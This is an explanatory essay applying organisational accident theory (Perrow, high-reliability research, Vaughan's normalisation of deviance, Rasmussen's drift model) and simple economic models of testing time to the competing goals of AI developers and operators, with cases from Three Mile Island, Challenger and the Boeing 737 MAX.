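# Competing objectives in AI organisations and their effect on accident prevention

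## How complex systems fail, and the goals of those who build and run AI

Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence try to avoid accidents, but they also pursue revenue, speed, market position, scientific standing and the favour of governments. Sociologists and engineers have studied this mixture of aims since the 1970s in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and the chemical industry, and many hold that it affects which accidents happen and how often. Over the past decade, a smaller group of researchers has begun to apply their ideas to AI.

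The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* shaped much of the later debate, offered an explanation of how an organisation's other goals can make an accident more likely even when nobody wants one. He argued that some systems will occasionally fail badly however hard people try, because small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and that pressure to produce leads to more small faults and so more ways for them to combine.

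### Three Mile Island

Perrow worked this out from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at about four in the morning, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, while instruments in the control room showed it closed, and cooling water escaped as steam. No gauge measured the water over the core, because the vessel was normally always full. The staff relied instead on the level in a neighbouring tank, which was high, and they cut back the emergency cooling water to stop that tank from filling completely. The core overheated and more than half of it melted, though the small release of radioactivity had no detectable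 effect on anyone's health. The staff had followed their training, which, as Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, covered the faults people expected but not the combination that occurred.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes an accident that involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow called this kind of event a normal accident, or system accident. It may be very rare, but it is "normal" because the way the system is built makes it inevitable. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) restricts the term to accidents in which everyone involved was trying very hard to play safe.

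### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned ways that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines a tightly coupled system as one in which a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time or slack for anyone to step in.

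A chemical plant that takes waste heat from one stage and uses it to warm another is interactively complex, because a fault can turn up somewhere far from its origin. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact in any surprising way with a breakdown near the end. Perrow calls that kind of system linear. He drew a chart with the two properties as its axes and placed some two dozen kinds of system on it. One example from each quarter:

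| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, people can understand what went wrong but cannot isolate the failure. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it survives them because a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Of the three, only a nuclear plant can fail in ways that are both confusing and fast.

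Systems can move on the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once it was feasible to keep aircraft in narrow lanes with set distances between them. An organisation's goals can push a system the other way during design, well before any manager tells anyone to hurry. Designers often add interactions for efficiency, and tight coupling can give the lowest operating costs and the highest throughput. American power companies took a reactor design from the nuclear navy, where it had been smaller and safer, and in Perrow's judgement scaled it up to an unsafe size to get economies of scale. Dulac and colleagues agree that designers accept complexity and tight coupling in return for performance, but they think Perrow is too pessimistic about the alternatives, because simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

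Goals also affect safety once the system is running. A system accident in its pure form needs no production pressure and happens without anyone doing anything seriously wrong. But Perrow adds that such pressure greatly increases the opportunities for small failures that can interact. He also separates system accidents from the far more common accidents in which a component simply fails and somebody could have prevented it. Production pressure is one of his three reasons why organisations let preventable accidents happen. The others are that investigators with an interest in the outcome tend to blame the staff on duty, so the company avoids a redesign, and that outsiders often suffer the harm. He gives the example of a large reinsurance company that found it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It cut its property inspectors and insured riskier buildings,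 and it came out ahead even though the public suffered more fires and explosions.

Perrow, the best-known theorist of technical complexity, placed a great deal of the blame for disasters on what organisations chose to do. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much as he had outlined, but Perrow denied that it was a true system accident. He said the same of the Bhopal gas leak, the *Challenger* explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and put all four down to large, avoidable mistakes. He reached the same conclusion about Fukushima, where the utility eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his view, complexity and coupling aided these disasters but did not cause them.

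### Organisations that seldom fail

A rival school started in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, when Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying organisations that seemed likely to fail but had not. According to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they studied the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. These became the first high-reliability organisations, meaning organisations that run a hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

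High-reliability organisations also had goals other than safety. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported that flight operations at sea showed the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of everything their group studied. Yet La Porte and a colleague reported that leaders in such organisations made safety a top priority alongside performance, and that people throughout the organisation agreed on this. Later research on high-reliability organisations described the habits that went with this priority, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) summarised for an AI audience in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Members study every failure and near miss, and grow uneasy when there are none. They distrust simple explanations, keep a few people constantly aware of what the system is doing,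 and rehearse for surprises. Anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

The high-reliability researchers hold that an organisation can make safety its top priority and keep it that way. Perrow, and later the political scientist Scott Sagan, hold that production pressure and the interests of groups inside the organisation will keep putting other goals ahead of safety.

### Where AI belongs on the chart

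Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI systems of the time in the complex but loosely coupled quadrant of Perrow's chart, with universities, and "future AI models" next to nuclear plants.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was already complex. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and nobody could tell from inspecting them how it would respond to a new input. Older machine translation systems worked in separate steps, with a check at each one. A single neural network later replaced those steps, which removed the checks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that using a single model does not mean fewer interacting parts, because treating a large model as one component hides the many components, inputs and human judgements that went into it.

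Coupling was still low in early 2023 because few systems fed one model's output into another. The paper predicted that coupling would increase, for example if a language model were connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car. Much of that change has since happened. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) finds both of Perrow's properties in AI that organisations have built into their workflows, because an output can pass quickly through automated steps into a decision that is hard to reverse. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes risks that emerge only when several AI agents interact, and gives scenarios from electricity grids and social welfare.

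There are reasons to doubt the placing all the same. Developers can often take software back: OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update three days after releasing it, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) records. A reactor crew has no earlier version of the core to restore. Perrow's own experience with software was also mixed. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. (A huge repair effort beforehand had helped.)

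Rolling back a model does not undo what people or machines have already done with its output, however, which suggests that coupling depends less on the model than on its surroundings. Many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but in the view of AHRQ, the US agency for health care research, only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Dietterich gives a similar example from AI. Across 15 deployments at public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police to catch 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff at an event can check each alarm by hand. The same software could run on an officer's body camera, but an officer who gets a false alarm while confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check it.

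We therefore learn little from calling "AI" tightly coupled in general. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions, anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment has to show which interactions occur in it.

### Developers, operators and their goals

Since so much depends on the surroundings, it matters who controls them. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models. An operator, such as a robotaxi firm, a hospital or an army, puts an AI system into use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a related distinction between AI methods, the applications built on them and their adoption, and predicts that the three will move at different speeds.

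Developers decide how to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it. Operators decide what to connect it to, how much time people get to check its output, and whether anyone can stop it. This division of work can provide good checks if each side knows its role, but it can also let problems go unchecked if each side assumes the other has looked for them.

Both kinds of organisation have goals besides safety:

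- Revenue: developers sell access to models, while operators sell services or use AI to provide them more cheaply.
- Speed: a developer wants its next model out before a rival's, and an operator wants its system running by the date it promised.
- Market share: customers who build their work around one product may be slow to leave it.
- Investor expectations: the people who paid for the computers, the cars or the staff want to see growth.
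- Scientific prestige: researchers want to be first with a result, and a teaching hospital likes to be known for new methods.
- National advantage: governments want their own country's developers in front, and armies want a capability before their adversaries have it.
- The benefits of the product itself: a better diagnosis, a safer journey, or hours saved on dull work.

Several of these are good goals, and the last is often the reason for building the system. Delay also harms people, because when a hospital spends another year testing a diagnostic tool that works, its patients go without it for that year. Revenue pays for safety research along with everything else. Dulac and colleagues observe that safety is not the main purpose of most organisations, and that an organisation concerned only with safety would never launch a spacecraft, fly an aircraft or generate electricity. For them the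 hard part is deciding how much risk to accept for which benefits. Engineers can inform that decision but cannot settle it, because it is partly moral and political.

How acceptable a risk is also depends on who bears it. Perrow thought the danger to the people who run a hazardous system might be acceptable, the danger to its users and to bystanders less so, and the danger to future generations least of all.

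## What organisation theory says about safety as one goal among several

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan compared the high-reliability researchers' theory with Perrow's by studying accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, even though no weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability side.

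### Two theories, premise by premise

By Sagan's account, which Daniel Little summarises in *High reliability organizations* (2019), the high-reliability researchers did not expect people to be perfectly rational. They believed that good design and good management could make up for familiar human weaknesses. That belief has several parts, and Perrow's theory gives a different answer to each:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
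|---|---|---|
| Goals | Leaders put safety first, and everyone else knows it | Safety competes with production and with the interests of groups inside the organisation |
| Backups | Duplicate equipment and double checks make the whole more reliable | Duplicates add complexity and tempt people to take more risk |
| Authority | The people nearest a danger can act on it at once | Complexity calls for local decisions and tight coupling for central ones, and an organisation can hardly have both |
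| Culture | Recruitment and shared values keep staff careful | Group loyalty, or a wish to look tough, can outweigh care |
| Training | Constant practice and simulation keep people ready | Nobody can rehearse a combination that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | People study accidents and near misses and correct the causes | People hide failures, or explain them in ways that suit the powerful |

The disagreement about goals carries over into most of the other disagreements. Backups, training and investigations all take time and money. An organisation that puts safety first will fund them, but where safety competes with other goals, each of these measures has to compete for funding. Reporting a near miss can also embarrass a colleague or delay a project.

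The two sides partly had different situations in mind when they discussed authority. The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this works because calling off a landing at sea is almost always safe, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. A pilot who does the same at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. Both situations arise in AI. Holding back a model's release rarely creates a new hazard, but switching off a system that a hospital relies on may create one.

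One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana bypassed the safety rules on their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately, without authorisation from Washington. The officers presumably did this to be sure they could fire if war came. According to the journalist Steve Connor, in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Sagan also found that somebody altered the evidence before investigators arrived, to hide what the officers had done from higher authorities.

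No missile left its silo, so high-reliability theorists can also cite the case as support. Leveson and colleagues remark that Sagan's near misses could show either that the Air Force was lucky or that its weapons were well defended. The altered evidence is harder to interpret in the Air Force's favour, because an organisation cannot correct problems that its own staff have hidden from it.

### Who sets the goals and who bears the risk

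Perrow welcomed Sagan's emphasis on the interests of groups inside organisations, but his own complaint was about elites. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that they were causing more and more systems with catastrophic potential to be built. The people who decide to build such systems seldom live next to them, and seldom see them fail badly, because a catastrophe needs so many conditions at once. After the Bhopal gas leak, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Each lacked some other condition for catastrophe, such as a nearby population or wind blowing towards it. Perrow suggests that the rarity of catastrophes may be an important reason why elites go on building risky systems.

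Power also affects what people learn after an accident. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) describes the inquiries into two crashes of Boeing 737s. Boeing's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The fault turned out to be in a rudder control unit, and the repair was very expensive. Silbey (2009) finds a similar bias in talk of "safety culture", which often focuses on the attitudes of the workers with the least authority and leaves out conflicts of interest.

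AI gives organisations a new way to blame people low in the hierarchy. Maas (2018) warns against relying on a human to supervise the system in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, an early attempt to apply Perrow's theory to AI policy. Without other changes, that person may have no real control and serve mainly to take the blame, a role he describes with the borrowed term "moral crumple zone".

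Perrow doubted that regulators would correct the imbalance. He attributed their failures to interests, influence and power, and *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) notes that complexity and coupling play only a small part in his explanation.

La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow in 1994, objecting to being cast as the optimists in a contest of theories. They said they had tried to describe how a few organisations performed so well, and had not promised that accidents would never happen there. Their earlier work supports this. In the abstract of a 1987 article, Rochlin and colleagues granted that the idea of normal accidents appears "as well grounded in experience as in theory". They were puzzled that the Navy did so well with young crews, a staff of officers that lost half its members every year, and a working environment that had to rebuild itself about every eighteen months.

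The reply narrows the dispute over whether accidents are inevitable but does less to answer Perrow's argument about power. The people who run a flight deck work beside the aircraft and share the danger, so they have a strong reason to agree on safety. Investors in an AI developer have no such reason when the harm falls on strangers. The leading AI developers are also young, none much more than a decade old, while *Organizing for Reliability* reports that all the organisations in the original project had taken many years to reach the performance that the researchers saw.

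### What competing goals add to a normal accident

On 26 October 1962, two days before the missile crisis ended, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas missile over the Pacific. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis, and it went ahead at four in the morning without further orders from Washington, as a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes. Crews at the base had meanwhile put nuclear warheads on nine other missiles. Arming missiles and testing them both made sense during an alert, but according to Sagan, nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from that base that week.

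This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. If normal accidents happen even when everyone tries hard to be safe, an organisation whose only goal was safety would still have some. The central puzzle is therefore what an organisation's other goals contribute to accidents.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why greater effort cannot prevent every accident. Every complex system runs with trivial faults all the time, such as a blown fuse or a warning light hidden behind a tag. Before an accident, the few faults that will combine to cause it look no different from the vast number that will not. If the parts can interact in billions of ways, some billion-to-one coincidence is almost bound to happen.

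Competing goals do not create this problem, but they can make the coincidences more frequent and the results worse by adding complexity, removing slack, causing more frequent small failures and preventing people from learning from near misses.

Systems usually become more complex because their designers want better performance. For example, the developer of an AI coding assistant that only suggests text can make it more useful, and easier to sell, by letting it run programs, read e-mail and install software. Each new connection gives faults another way to spread. The developer may then add an automatic monitor to keep the assistant in check, but Maas warns that such safety devices are also extra parts, which can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly.

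Slack tends to disappear once the system is in use. Woods, in *How to Design a Safety organization*, writes that people under pressure to produce give up tasks that serve long-term goals such as safety. The margins shrink, and the same pressure reduces cross-checks between teams, so nobody is well placed to notice. Maas mentions algorithms that advise courts on sentencing. Biased data can distort the advice, but courts act on it slowly enough for somebody to spot a mistake. A court that cleared its backlog by accepting the advice automatically would lose that chance. Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee that mistakes are caught. Maas cites the semi-autonomous Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War as an example of operators approving a system's requests out of habit.

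Haste also produces more small failures, which greatly raises the risk of accidents that require several at once. Suppose an accident requires four independent faults, each present on a given day with probability *p*. The probability that all four are present is *p*⁴. If haste doubles *p*, this becomes (2*p*)⁴, or 16*p*⁴, so accidents become sixteen times as likely. Real faults are often linked, since one tired team can make several mistakes in a week, and this makes a coincidence even more likely. AI systems have many faults that could combine in this way. Maas cites a 2004 estimate of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of industrial software, or 1,500 to 5,000 in a program of 100,000 lines. A developer that cuts testing short to meet a launch date leaves more of them in place.

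Near misses could reveal some of these faults, but people need a reason to report them. Maas describes a team at an AI developer that finds an apparently insignificant anomaly while working towards a tight deadline, when reporting it would be inconvenient. Rival developers could also learn from each other's incidents, but each may fear that the details would reveal how its system works. Some AI systems are also so opaque that nobody knows what a near miss would look like. Even visible near misses can attract little attention. Dekker and Nyce point out that two years before the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, another tanker, the *Stuyvesant*, leaked about a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska. The oil never reached the shore, and few people paid attention.

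Added complexity is the hardest of these to reverse, because removing it means rebuilding the product, while an organisation can restore its testing budget or reporting system without doing so. It also fits Perrow's theory most closely, since it makes a system more prone to normal accidents even if everyone who later runs it is careful.

Maas expects these problems to be less severe in some uses of AI. People can catch errors when decisions take effect slowly, and everyone involved in health care or transport has an interest in safe operation, which gives them a reason to share lessons. He thinks neither protection holds in direct competition, especially on the battlefield, where speed is an advantage and an opponent is trying to deceive the system.

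### Drifting towards the edge

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can become less safe without anybody deciding to take more risk. In his model, people have some freedom in how they do their work, within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second. The third is the edge of safe operation, and an accident is likely beyond it.

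Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do things to keep their workload manageable. Both tend to move the work closer to an accident. People feel cost and tiredness every day, but they can rarely see how close they are to an accident. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but the pressures remain when a campaign ends.

Rasmussen applied this kind of thinking to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. As Leveson and colleagues retell his analysis, different people made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how those decisions would interact. Each decision could be right in its own setting. Developers and operators of AI can easily repeat the pattern. For example, a developer may test a model on the assumption that a person will check its output, while the operator cuts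 back on checking because the developer has tested the model.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that the event that sets off such an accident matters less than it seems to, because without it another event would have set the accident off. The model's weakness is that nobody can measure the distance to the edge beforehand. After an accident, almost any earlier saving can be made to look like a step towards it.

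NASA's Space Shuttle programme gives some idea of how far an organisation can move away from putting safety first. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, each of which allowed it to fly with a possible problem unresolved, and that it had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, while managers were saying that safety came first, NASA gave its Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

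### The *Challenger* launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the best-known study of such a drift, in her 1996 book on the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the Shuttle's booster rockets. For years engineers had seen and openly recorded that hot gas was eroding the seals. They took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Every joint also had a second seal, which people trusted to hold if the first failed.

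On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argued by teleconference against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold would make the booster seals fail. The launch had already slipped several times. As Barkett and colleagues describe it, schedule pressure had gradually reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but now those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers. After launch, both the first and second seals failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

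Vaughan found that the engineers and managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger were competent, followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the flight was safe. Years of small decisions had changed what counted as an acceptable risk, a process that she named the normalisation of deviance. Many people had assumed instead that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Scholars call this kind of manager an "amoral calculator", someone who breaks a safety rule if the gain is larger than the likely loss.

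The two accounts differ on when competing goals influence a decision. In the "amoral calculator" account, managers know which choice is safe and reject it in favour of another goal. In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, the schedule and budget had already influenced which evidence people asked for and how they interpreted it, so by the time of the launch they saw no conflict between safety and their other goals.

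Fines and liability should deter people who weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty, because they raise the cost of breaking it. They do much less to deter people who think they are obeying the rules. Dekker and Nyce describe how Feldman, a scholar of the Shuttle accidents, set out the organisational causes and then proposed training engineers to prevent harm, with penalties up to the loss of their licence. Dekker and Nyce object that this puts the burden back on individuals and leaves the institution unchanged.

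Both kinds of behaviour exist. The reinsurance company in Perrow's example, which cut its inspectors because currency trading was more profitable, is much closer to the calculating kind than NASA is. Outsiders will often struggle to tell the two kinds apart, because the schedule takes priority over safety in both.

### Four mechanisms, the 737 MAX and AI developers

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues applied Vaughan's idea to the leading AI developers. They argued that four mechanisms from the research on older disasters are now at work in AI.

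Production pressure makes safety checks look like obstacles and shifts the burden of proof towards those who want to wait. In AI, this pressure comes from competition among a handful of developers and from the rivalry between the United States and China. An evaluation may delay a release, and a team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses may find one that blocks a product.

Past success creates false assurance. When a model passes its evaluations and no disaster follows its release, people take the result as support for both the model and the evaluations. This makes it harder to argue for stricter evaluations of the next model, even though that model is more capable.

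Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for cases where the division of labour and the chain of reporting keep information from people who need it, without anyone deliberately hiding it. At an AI developer, safety researchers, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives. Researchers may write up a serious finding but have no authority to change the release.

Outside oversight weakens as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate. AI developers had little outside oversight to begin with. They write their own safety frameworks, run most of the evaluations and decide whether they have complied. They also employ most of the people with the expertise to oversee them.

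Barkett and colleagues' parallel for this last mechanism is the Boeing 737 MAX, which is also their clearest case of competition shaping a design. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and Boeing could have the result certified as a variant of the existing model, which spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

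The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its airframe had been designed for, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. At each step, somebody judged the change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

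Here competition had added complexity through MCAS, software that made up for a physical mismatch. It had also removed slack, because MCAS acted on one sensor's reading without checking it against another. Neither crash was a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, since one bad sensor was enough to start the sequence and engineers could have foreseen it.

The case that deviance has been normalised is weaker for AI than for Boeing, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several of the reasons. They chose disasters with unusually full records, which can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. The full evidence of normalised deviance appears only after an accident. Until then, the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks are consistent with their argument, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose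 using the direction of the revisions to tell the two apart. Anomalies are also harder to identify in AI, where it is often unclear whether a behaviour is one, whereas an engineer can inspect a seal and measure the erosion. AI developers are also much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough while the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also treat companies and governments together, although the two have different incentives.

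Their evidence for production pressure is another weakness. To support the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, they cite works about AI races and cooperation between developers, including a formal model and a philosopher's book from 2014. These works can explain why a shift would be likely, but showing that it has happened would require evidence from inside the companies.

### Objections from Hopkins and Leveson

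Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, argues that very few of them are normal accidents and that most come from poor management. He has said the same of Three Mile Island. Perrow himself gave this some support, writing that people at all levels of the company that ran the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but what alarmed him was the thought that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had.

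If Hopkins is right, competing goals matter more than Perrow's theory allows, because managers decide on budgets, staffing and schedules. Hopkins's book on the 737 MAX is subtitled *The perils of profit-driven engineering*. But managers can be incompetent or badly informed without being under any pressure, so not every management failure comes from putting profit before safety.

Some accidents fit neither explanation. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 35 square metres of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The designers had divided the metal skin into small panels with straps between them, and they had good reasons to believe that a tear would open only one panel. Downer calls such an event an "epistemic accident", one that follows from a well-founded belief that proves false. He expects more of these accidents in highly innovative systems. Even a well-managed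 AI developer therefore takes on this kind of risk when it competes to be first with new methods.

Leveson and colleagues object to both schools. They point out that commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate, although Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems. They add that mining, which he placed much lower on his chart, has always been dangerous. They argue that risk depends on the design of a particular system, and that an industry as a whole has no fixed place on the chart.

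They also accuse both schools of confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. In 1999 the *Mars Polar Lander* crashed although every part had worked as specified. The legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines. A chemical plant can likewise produce reliably while poisoning its neighbours. An AI model that always follows instructions is reliable, but it is unsafe if someone asks it for help with a cyberattack.

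The distinction changes how competing goals affect safety. Leveson and colleagues argue that employees can reliably do exactly what the organisation asks and still cause an accident, because the organisation has asked for the wrong thing. An organisation therefore cannot make every goal safe to pursue just by ensuring that everyone does their job well, so its goals matter from the first specification onwards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this engineering tradition.

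Leveson and colleagues doubt that high-reliability organisations offer much guidance on conflicts between goals, because those organisations had so few of them. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart. High-reliability researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences, but priorities would have been different in wartime. The technology in these organisations was also stable and well understood. The only organisation that Leveson and colleagues could confidently say had put safety first in everything was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding. It had not lost a submarine to hull failure in 45 years but, unlike an AI developer, it has one narrow aim, no competitors and no need to make a profit.

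Safety and speed may conflict less than managers suppose. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. These results surprised the managers, though safety engineers would probably have expected them.

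## Formal models of the trade-off between safety and speed

Economists study competing goals with models of organisations far simpler than NASA, in which everyone knows the costs and the odds and picks the option with the best expected result. Nobody in these models gradually comes to accept more danger or hides evidence. The models therefore describe real companies poorly, but they show how much risk would remain even if everyone were careful, well informed and self-interested.

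### How long one firm tests

Suppose a developer has finished a model and has to decide how many weeks, *t*, to test it before release. Each week costs *R* in lost revenue. Without testing, the model would cause a serious accident with probability *p*₀. Testing removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each week, so after *t* weeks the probability is *p*₀ exp(−*kt*), where a larger *k* means more effective testing. An accident would cost the firm *L*. The firm picks the *t* that minimises

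*Rt* + *p*₀ exp(−*kt*) *L*

More testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected cost of an accident faster than it loses revenue. If testing reduces the remaining risk at a proportional rate of *k* per week and an accident would cost *L*, the expected cost falls at a weekly rate of *k* times the remaining risk times *L*. The firm therefore stops testing when the remaining risk reaches *R*/(*kL*), where *R* is the revenue lost per week of testing.

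This calculation uses invented figures. In every row, *p*₀ is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, so each week of testing removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk.

| | Cost of a week's delay | Accident cost that the firm counts | Testing | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm on its own | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.8 weeks | 5% |
| A rival launches | $100 million | $2 billion | 1.4 weeks | 10% |
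| Firm also counts harm to others | $50 million | $20 billion | 7.4 weeks | 0.5% |

When a rival's launch doubles the firm's loss from waiting, the firm halves its testing and the risk doubles, even though its managers care about accidents as much as before.

If the firm tests its model, the risk remaining at release is *R*/(*kL*), which does not depend on the initial danger *p*₀. A firm with a more dangerous model therefore tests it for longer but releases it at the same level of risk. A firm whose untested model carries a risk of 5 percent or less does not test it. Better testing methods lower the remaining risk, but the firm also releases earlier, which offsets part of the gain. If *k* doubles to 1, the remaining risk halves to 2.5 percent and testing time falls to 2.1 weeks.

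Counting harm to other people makes the largest difference. Economists use "external harm" for the part of an accident's cost that falls on people other than the organisation that caused it, which is $18 billion in the example. Testing for 7.4 weeks instead of 2.8 costs the firm another $230 million and lowers the total expected accident cost from $1 billion to $100 million. The benefit to society is far larger than the cost of the extra testing. But the firm's own expected loss falls by only $90 million, so a firm that counts only its own losses will not do the extra testing.

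A firm may escape most of the cost of an accident because the victims are not its customers, nobody can prove the source of the harm, or the damage exceeds the firm's assets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse or delayed, and gives the example of harm to people depicted in AI-generated intimate images without their consent.

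Making the firm pay for all the harm would not quite solve the problem, because delay has external costs too. If customers also lose $50 million for every week without the product, the best choice for society is a 6-week delay, which leaves a 1 percent risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives a liability rule from a model of a single developer. The developer's liability should equal the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the customers' benefit as a multiple of the developer's profit. Here *C* is 1, so the firm should be liable for $10 billion, half of the $20 billion harm, and a firm facing that loss does stop at 1 percent. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) likewise finds that full liability is not always best once a regulator also chooses how long to delay wider access.

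Many of the disagreements among the models below stem from different assumptions about how competition affects *R* and *L*. Risk rises if competition mainly increases what a firm loses by waiting, and falls if it mainly increases what a firm loses by causing an accident.

### What staff are paid for

The model so far treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, the firm's leaders may want 2.8 weeks of thorough testing but get worse testing because they reward their staff for other things. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

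Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home remodelling, where homeowners seldom offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. They argue that this is because a homeowner can easily check the date but can hardly measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. In their model, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it as the customer asks. Once there is a bonus for speed, every hour on unmeasured work costs the builder money, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract contains no bonus. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

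A release date works like the builder's deadline. Everyone can see whether a model came out on the day, but an accident that somebody prevented leaves no trace. Since most releases cause no disaster, careless testers will usually have the same record as thorough ones. If launches bring bonuses and promotions, people will therefore neglect accident prevention, even under leaders who sincerely want it. (Statistical studies of older industries have looked for this effect around deadlines and earnings targets.)

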